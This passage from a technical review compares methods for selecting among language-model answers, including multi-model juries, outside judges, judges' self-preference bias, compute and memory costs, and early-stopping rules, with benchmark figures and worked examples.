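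However, part of the jury's 20-point lead on AIME 2024 comes from its members being better solvers. When the four models answered the questions directly, their vote was right 70% of the time, more than the 56.7% that an oracle could get by choosing among Qwen3-235B's candidates. Leaving out either Claude or Kimi cut the panel's accuracy to 50%, while leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

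Liu compared panels of several samples from one model with mixed panels of one sample from each of several models, keeping the average accuracy of panel members equal. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points, so mixing models clearly helped only on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

Liu didn't have a different general-purpose model give the 0-to-10 scores, so these results can't separate the effect of using a different judge from the effect of solving the question again. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) varied the judge by having 21 open models evaluate solutions to nine sets of questions. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

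The gain from judging was measured as the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the share of all solutions that are right. If half of a model's solutions are right, and 65% of those the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves, slightly larger when the judge was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. They also shrank as the solver's and judge's own solutions became more alike.

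This supports using an outside judge, but some of the difference between self-judging and outside judging may come from the quality of the candidate answers. A strong model can gain much more by choosing among solutions from weaker models in other families than by choosing among its own, most of which are already right.

Lu and colleagues also found that stronger solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. This is consistent with a model having the same blind spots when it judges as when it solves, but a strong model's remaining errors also come from harder questions, where any judge would struggle. They attribute the small gains to newer models already checking their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

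### Mistakes that all the judges share

No method based on agreement can catch an error that every model makes. In Liu's statistical model, the chance that M models all give the same wrong answer is

P(all M are wrong) × s^M,

where s is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 30% of questions and s is 0.7, they agree on a wrong answer 7.2% of the time. If s is 0.3, they do so 0.2% of the time.

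Liu's four models never agreed on a wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 0.4% of MATH-500 questions, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, where having ten fixed options makes models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. The GPQA figure covers only six questions. In two of them, the models were right but the grading program didn't recognise their wording. In a third, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. They made a clearer shared error on a physics question, where all four counted a particle's revolutions in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

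Other tests found much more overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a strong link between a model's capability and how closely its errors match those of other models. If so, a second opinion would help less as models improve. But Liu's replacement jury of Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still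 beat Qwen3-235B's own vote on all seven benchmarks, by 0.9 to 20 points.

### Choosing an answer or solving the question?

A capable outside judge can ignore the candidates and work out the answer itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested whether judges do this, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can read video frames, wrote eight candidates per question. A judge then looked at frames from the video and picked an answer.

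On the 1,837 questions in Video-Holmes, a random candidate was right 55.6% of the time and the majority vote 58.9%. At least one of the eight candidates was right 78.8% of the time, so a perfect judge would gain about 20 points over the vote. Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.05 points, or one question, when it judged its own candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models, gained 3.1 points when it judged the same candidates.

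In the study's control, the judge answers the same question without seeing the candidate answers. If it does as well without them, the system isn't benefiting from selection, and a developer could have the judge answer directly. The table shows outside judges' accuracy, in per cent, with and without the candidates. Muse Spark 1.1 is Meta's model, and Phi-3.5-Vision is a small open model.

| Question set | Judge | Judge alone | Judge with candidates | Majority vote |
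|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Video-Holmes | Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 59.1 |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 79.2 |
| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.4 | 88.5 | 79.1 |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| VRBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by 8 points, but it was slightly more accurate without the candidates, so the gain came from using a better model rather than from selection. On Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the vote when answering alone and above it when shown the candidates, so the candidates helped. On VRBench, the candidates helped both judges by about 4 points, but both were still less accurate than the vote, which was right 91% of the time.

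The judges also sometimes picked an option that none of the eight candidates had given. The usual scoring counts such a pick as a success if it is right. When the researchers counted only picks from among the candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on Video-Holmes fell from 3.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

An outside judge also has to be strong to improve on the vote. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 7 points below the vote, and on another set, EgoSchema, it picked the first option 8 points more often than that option was right. On Video-Holmes, Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing over the vote when it judged Muse's candidates. Muse gained 2.8 points over the vote when it judged Qwen's candidates and 0.8 when it judged its own, though the 0.8-point gain could be chance.

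On TempCompass, Qwen3.5-27B picked the most common answer among its own candidates 95.1% of the time, so its judging mostly gave the same result as counting votes, with more compute. It scored only 27.7% on Video-Holmes without the candidates, but a length limit had cut its reasoning short, so the study overstates how much it gained from seeing them.

### Training a judge from the generator's own answers

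A judge can start from the same model as the generator if it learns something the generator didn't. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, started from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the task, and trained a modified copy to predict the reasoning that led to an answer, given the question and the answer. Each candidate's score is the average log-probability that the copy gives to the candidate's reasoning.

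Korman trained the copy on the generator's own attempts, sorted into right and wrong with an answer key. Korman first trained it only to predict the reasoning in correct attempts, but it tended to ignore the answer. Adding a second objective made the copy useful as a judge. This objective raises the copy's log-probability for reasoning that led to right answers above its log-probability for reasoning that led to wrong ones, until the difference reaches a set margin.

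Korman tested this with 32 candidates per question, on the questions where some candidates were right and some wrong. One of the two tasks was Countdown, where the model must reach a target number using arithmetic on four given numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Generator's own log-probability | 75.7 | 63.1 |
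| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |

The gain on Countdown is large, and most of it came from questions where the majority was wrong. On those, the inverse model found a right answer 92.9% of the time, while the vote found one 38.8% of the time. A learned judge isn't much use for Countdown, though, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression reaches the target.

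On GSM8K, the inverse model's lead over the majority vote was within noise. It did better than the vote when the majority was wrong (38.3% against 19.3%) and worse when the majority was right (92.7% against 99.7%), and these differences nearly cancelled out. Choosing by the generator's own log-probability did slightly worse than picking at random.

The inverse model started from the same weights as the generator, so its advantage came from the labels, as with the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained.

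### Do judges favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models can recognise text they wrote, such as news summaries, and rate it more highly. Because a judge's own answer may deserve the higher rating, later studies compare that rating with how others rate the same text.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding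 to style or content rather than names. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which judges are right.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of human annotators and twelve model judges on the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related generator, the judge favoured its family's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. However, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

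These biases matter less for best-of-N when one generator writes all the candidates, because a judge that adds a point to everything in that generator's style still picks the same winner. They can change the result when candidates come from several models, as in the coding systems that choose among patches by Claude, Gemini and o4-mini.

A judge's bias can change which answer wins if it favors some candidates over others. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges tend to overrate text that is predictable to them. If a judge adds 3 points to the most typical candidate and none to an unusual one, a typical answer that deserves a 5 beats an unusual one that deserves a 7. A generator that grades its own candidates is vulnerable to this bias because its most typical answers are also the most predictable to it.

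### From right answers to preferences and harms

Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer. The jury relies on this because it counts how often independent solvers reach the same result. Liu extended it to programs by running them on the same inputs and counting identical outputs as agreement. When all four models' programs behaved alike, they passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% otherwise. This method can't compare two tactful replies to a grieving user, because replies can't be run to produce outputs.

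Preference reward models also differ from the judges in *Selecting or Solving?* because they can't write answers, so any gain from adding one must come from choosing. A chatbot that acts as judge might have written a better answer itself, so a developer who uses one should check how well it answers the questions alone.

The evidence from human preferences is less favourable to outside judges. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed more with one another (0.46) than with the human annotators (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 8.9% of the judgements, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. A vote among them scored slightly below the best single judge. Judges from the same family agreed about as much as judges from different families (0.30 against 0.29), so picking a judge from another company would not have added much independence.

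Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the label, so some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. The test also contains little information about harm, because annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie.

A judge can also measure a real property of the answers that is irrelevant to their quality. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions and chose among them with checkers of varying quality. Selection with a perfect checker reached 77.2% accuracy, and randomly reversing 10% of its verdicts cut that to 53.1%. Selection with a checker that tested only whether answers followed the required format reached 21.3%, about the same as no selection. A judge of helpfulness that mainly responds to a polite tone could fail in the same way.

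The main argument for an outside judge in alignment is that a model would bring some of the same flaws to choosing among its answers as to writing them. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate it.

A user asks whether mixing bleach and vinegar makes a stronger cleaner. The mixture releases chlorine gas, but the generator has wrongly learned that the mixture is safe. It recommends the mixture in 80% of its answers, and only the 20% that warn against it are acceptable.

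Now the system draws four candidates, and the generator scores them using the same false belief, so every answer that recommends the mixture outscores every warning. The user gets a warning only if all four candidates are warnings, which happens about once in 600 tries, so selection makes the system much worse. With 16 candidates, at least one is a warning 97% of the time, but the self-selector almost never returns one.

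An outside judge without the false belief picks an answer with a warning whenever there is one, which is 59% of the time with four candidates. Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge shares the generator's false belief on a fraction q of many questions like this one. Choosing with this judge beats a random pick if q is below about two thirds with four candidates, or below about 79% with 16.

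An outside judge is therefore worth having even if it shares many of the generator's errors, as long as it doesn't share nearly all of them. How many it shares depends on where its knowledge came from. If the people who compared answers for a reward model didn't know about chlorine gas, they may have preferred the confident recommendation, and the reward model would then share the generator's flaw. A developer can estimate q by collecting prompts on which the generator is usually wrong and counting how often the judge prefers the wrong answer.

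## What does each way of choosing cost?

We can count the computation for one case, in which a generator with 7 billion parameters answers a 100-token prompt with 16 candidates of 300 tokens each and a selector picks one.

The generator writes 4,800 tokens whichever selector is used. It runs the whole network once per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Scoring is faster per token, since the text already exists and a model can process all of it in one pass. A 7-billion-parameter reward model processes the prompt with each of the 16 candidates, at 400 tokens per pair, or 6,400 tokens in all. The second pass of ICDPO, which finds each candidate's probability without the demonstrations, also processes 6,400. Processing the prompt once and reusing the result for every candidate cuts either total to 4,900.

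The reward model and ICDPO differ mainly in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. ICDPO generates and scores candidates with the same model, while a separate reward model of that size adds another 14 GB. During generation, a model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token, known as the KV cache. In LLaMA 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so 16 candidates and a shared prompt need only about 2.6 GB.

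Scoring a candidate with a reward model takes much less time than writing it. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, timed both on one graphics processor. A 3-billion-parameter generator took 7.1 seconds to write a candidate of about 500 tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.06 seconds to score it. At 14 milliseconds per token, the generator was probably writing one candidate at a time. Writing 16 candidates together would take less time per candidate, so scoring would be a larger share of the total time, though probably still a small one.

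The table shows what each selector adds to the 4,800 written tokens. It assumes two demonstrations of 400 tokens each, processed once for all 16 candidates, and written verdicts of 200 tokens.

| Selector | Extra tokens processed | Extra tokens written | Extra memory for models | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | None | A program that extracts and matches final answers |
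| Average log-probability | 0 | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | 6,400 | 0 | 14 GB | Thousands of labelled comparisons, or a public reward model |
| ICDPO | 7,200 | 0 | None | Two good example answers |
| ReFeri, scoring one demonstration | 20,000 | 0 | None | Two worked examples |
| Generator's written verdicts, in a knockout | 10,500 | 3,000 | None | Written criteria |
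| Three other models of the same size, each answering once | 300 | 900 | 42 GB | A program that matches final answers |

Majority vote and average log-probability need no extra pass because they use only what the generator has already produced.

The compute needed for written verdicts is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how much the judge writes. At 200 tokens each, the 15 verdicts in a knockout tournament add 63% to the number of tokens written. A judge that reasons for 1,000 tokens per comparison would write 15,000 tokens, three times as many as the candidates contain.

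The panel uses few tokens, but the models Liu used, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost far more per token than a 7-billion-parameter model. Few developers could hold them all in memory, so most would pay other companies to run them.

Labels are a one-off cost that a developer can spread over every prompt the system answers. ICDPO needs only two examples, but in its main experiments a chat model wrote them, and someone had already paid for labels to align that model.

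### The price of demonstrations

Song and colleagues compared the compute ICDPO needs with that of best-of-N using a reward model. The generator produces the log-probability with demonstrations as it writes, and the pass without demonstrations takes about as much compute as a reward model's pass, so the main extra compute comes from the longer prompt. Two 400-token demonstrations add 800 tokens to process if all the candidates share the stored computation, and 12,800 if the software reprocesses them for each of 16 candidates.

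Prefix caching keeps the stored computation for later prompts too, so the demonstrations add almost no work after the first request. Every request must begin with the same text, which prevents drawing new demonstrations each time. Song and colleagues tried four fixed sets of demonstrations, and the results were close to those with random demonstrations and still better than external selection. They also tried state space models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, so a developer can process the demonstrations once and start every answer from the saved summary.

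ICDPO got its best results by retrieving similar demonstrations for each prompt. This works against the saving, because the prefix changes between prompts and a system can't reuse a cached copy.

RAIN, which searches through partial answers and judges them as it goes, is much slower. Song and colleagues found that its released code took about 50 seconds per answer, so they compared it with ICDPO on only 800 prompts, which would take about 11 hours at that speed.

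ReFeri needs more computation than ICDPO because it puts each candidate into the prompt among the demonstrations. A cache covers only the text before the first difference between prompts, so the system has to process everything after the candidate again. With k demonstrations of 400 tokens each, the full version makes k passes and processes 400·k·(k + 1) tokens for each candidate. For 16 candidates, that is 38,400 tokens with two demonstrations and 192,000 with five, the number of demonstrations Lee and colleagues used on several benchmarks. Scoring only the closest of the five demonstrations reduces the total to 38,400. If another model wrote the candidates, the scoring model also needs a pass over each one for the forward score.

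### What the developer needs access to

Majority votes and written verdicts, like reward models, need only the text of the candidates. Average log-probability requires the probability of each token the generator wrote, which some interfaces return with the text. Self-certainty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a list of the few most likely tokens isn't enough.

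ICDPO's second pass scores a finished answer, so it needs an interface that accepts supplied text and returns the probability of each token. The interface Song and colleagues used for GPT-3.5-turbo did not do this. Asking the model to answer again without demonstrations would not have helped, because it would have written a different answer.

A locally run model provides these probabilities for any text. A developer who uses a remote generator can score its answers with a local model, as Lee and colleagues did when they used LLaMA-3.1-8B to score answers by GPT-4o. This loses the main advantage of self-selection, which is not having to run a second model. It also changes what the score measures, because the local model's probabilities reflect its own habits and knowledge.

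### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Generating the candidates takes most of the compute, so generating fewer saves the most. In the simplest approach, the system draws one candidate at a time and stops when a score passes a threshold. If the threshold is at percentile t of the generator's answers, the system needs 1/(1 − t) candidates on average and returns an answer with an average percentile of (1 + t)/2. Best-of-N reaches an average percentile of N/(N + 1). The system can match that with an average of (N + 1)/2 candidates, or 8.5 for best-of-16. This assumes that it knows where each score falls among the generator's possible answers.

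The drawback is waiting. Sixteen candidates written in parallel can take little longer than one, whereas 8.5 candidates written in turn take 8.5 times as long. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (November 2026) proposes a compromise with at most two batches. It doesn't cap the waiting time. Instead, it sets a price for each candidate and each second, and draws a second batch only if the expected gain in percentile exceeds the price. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, a second batch of n candidates raises it on average by

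n/(n + 1) − u + u^(n+1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the first batch's best answer is at the 90th percentile. Eight more candidates would raise it by 0.032 on average. Suppose also that there is a penalty of 0.001 per candidate and 0.004 per second. A second batch will probably take about as long as the first. If the first took 2 seconds, the penalty for the second would be 0.016, less than the expected gain, so the system draws it. If the first took 10 seconds, perhaps because the server was busy, the penalty would be 0.048, and the system stops.

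In simulations with 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set, the rule matched the quality of best-of-40 while reducing the combined total of candidates generated and waiting time by 0% to 28%. The saving was 28% when a batch's time grew in proportion to its size and one second of waiting counted as much as 100 candidates. When a batch's time didn't depend on its size, the rule saved at most 0.5%, because a larger first batch took no longer and a second batch meant another full wait. When waiting wasn't counted, the rule saved 10%, compared with 25% for a version that knew the true percentiles. The simulations calculated waiting times from a formula, so the savings on a real server could differ.

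If a reward model's scores show whether an answer is acceptable, a simpler rule can be used, stopping after 16 candidates if the best one scores above zero. In their small film-review experiment, Rho and Lee found that this rule cut the average time by 23%, from 7.98 seconds for a single batch of 32 to 6.16 seconds, but let through 225 unacceptable answers instead of 210.

### Stopping when the candidates agree

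For questions with a final answer, the system can also stop sampling once it is clear which answer the generator gives most often. Singh and Chowdhury's method (November 2026) treats this decision as a series of bets.

1. Draw a candidate and extract its final answer. Open an account containing 1 for each new answer.
2. Before the next candidate, stake part of each account, at even odds, on the candidate giving that answer. The stake grows with the answer's share of the candidates so far and with their reward-model scores.
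3. Stop when an account reaches its limit, and return the highest-scoring candidate with that answer.
4. If the number of candidates reaches a cap, return the answer with the largest share, weighted by reward.

If an answer makes up half or less of the generator's output, betting on it at even odds makes no profit on average, so the account betting on it rarely grows large. Singh and Chowdhury set the limits so that the chance of any such answer ever reaching its limit is at most 10%. A bad reward model can slow the test but can't push that chance above 10%.

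For the first answer to appear, the test stops when the account passes 20, and each stake can be at most 80% of the account. If every later candidate agrees and the stake is always the largest allowed, the account grows by a factor of 1.8 each time and passes 20 after six more candidates, so the test stops at seven in total. One disagreement at the largest stake cuts the account to a fifth.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on MATH500. ConSol is an earlier stopping rule that compares the two most common answers and doesn't use a reward model.

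| Method | Cap of 24: accuracy | Cap of 24: average candidates | Cap of 512: accuracy | Cap of 512: average candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a reward model | 71.0% | 24 | 69.8% | 512 |
| Reward-weighted vote, no early stop | 74.2% | 24 | 77.8% | 512 |
| ConSol | 75.4% | 8.0 | 74.8% | 12.3 |
| Betting test | 74.4% | 15.6 | 78.0% | 196 |

At the smaller cap, the betting test saves about a third of the candidates without losing accuracy, but ConSol did slightly better with half as many. The betting test is more accurate than ConSol only at the larger cap, where it solves 16 more of the 500 problems but uses 16 times as many candidates. It also saves few candidates when the generator is uncertain. With Llama-3-8B and a cap of 24, it drew 22.5 candidates on average.

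The guarantee covers only the answer the generator usually gives, which may be wrong. A generator that keeps repeating the same mistake will pass the test quickly. Like majority vote, both rules fail on open-ended replies.

### Dropping candidates after a few words

The system can also start all the candidates and finish only one. In *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes until no two candidates are identical, then adds 20 more tokens to each. At each of these positions, a program computes one number per candidate, describing how the model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer, and picks the candidate whose number is closest to the others'. The system finishes the candidate picked most often and drops the rest.

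In an example from Wang and colleagues, all the candidates differ from one another by token 18. If that happened here, the generator would write 38 tokens for each of the 16 candidates (608 tokens), drop 15 of them, and write 262 more tokens to finish the last. The total would be 870 tokens instead of 4,800.

Wang and colleagues measured a nearly 50% reduction in waiting time. They also calculated that cache memory falls by over 90% for ten or more candidates, but they left out the 20 extra tokens. With those tokens included, the saving in this case is 87%. The model itself still takes up 14 GB, so total memory use falls only from about 16.6 GB to 14.4 GB. The saving matters much more for long reasoning, where sixteen candidates of 10,000 tokens would fill about 84 GB of cache.

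Accuracy was about the same as with full best-of-N on three of four reasoning benchmarks, and sometimes better. It was slightly lower on MATH, especially compared with a reward model trained for mathematics. The method picks the most typical start, so, like majority vote, it probably does badly when the generator's usual approach is wrong. It also needs the generator's internal states, which means running the generator locally.

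### Spending less on checking

When checks are expensive, a system can write all 16 candidates and run fewer checks. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) breaks candidates into claims that several of them share, such as which organ a medical image shows. Each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't mention it, so one check can raise some candidates' scores and lower others'. The system runs the check with the largest expected effect on the top score per unit of cost, updates the scores, and repeats until the budget runs out or no check seems worth its cost.

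In the ideal case, the 16 candidates cover every combination of four yes/no claims. Checking each claim once then identifies the right candidate in four checks, whereas checking whole candidates can take 15 checks.

The experiments showed much smaller benefits. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates each, the method beat majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and only two of the four gains were clearly different from zero. Most of the checks were barely better than chance at telling right candidates from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues assigned the costs themselves (1 for a simple lookup, 4 for a model's judgement of a claim, 8 for a judgement of a whole answer), so the results don't show a saving in time or money.

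A panel of models can save calls by asking the later members only if the earlier ones disagree, as in the agreement cascade Liu proposes. Suppose two of four models answer first, and the other two answer only if the first two disagree. Suppose also that each model is right 95% of the time, roughly the level on MATH-500, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu found for models from different families. The first two are then both right 92.5% of the time, and the system makes about 2.2 calls per problem on average instead of four. If each model is right only 35% of the time, as on GPQA, the average could be as high as 3.5.

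Stopping early loses little accuracy in this design, because when the first two models agree on a wrong answer, the other two could at best have produced a tie.

### Moving the cost into training

A developer can also avoid selecting at every prompt by training the generator to imitate best-of-N, so that a single answer is about as good as the best of several. Two methods from 2024 do this. BOND, from Google DeepMind, trains the generator towards the distribution of answers that best-of-N would return, using extra samples to estimate how each answer ranks. BoNBoN, from researchers at the University of Chicago, trains it to imitate the best of N answers and to prefer the best to the worst. Drawing 16 candidates of 300 tokens for each of 100,000 training prompts takes 480 million tokens. Each later prompt then saves 4,500 tokens, so the savings exceed the tokens used for sampling after about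 107,000 prompts, not counting the training. But the generator also learns the reward model's mistakes, and a developer who changes the reward model has to train again.
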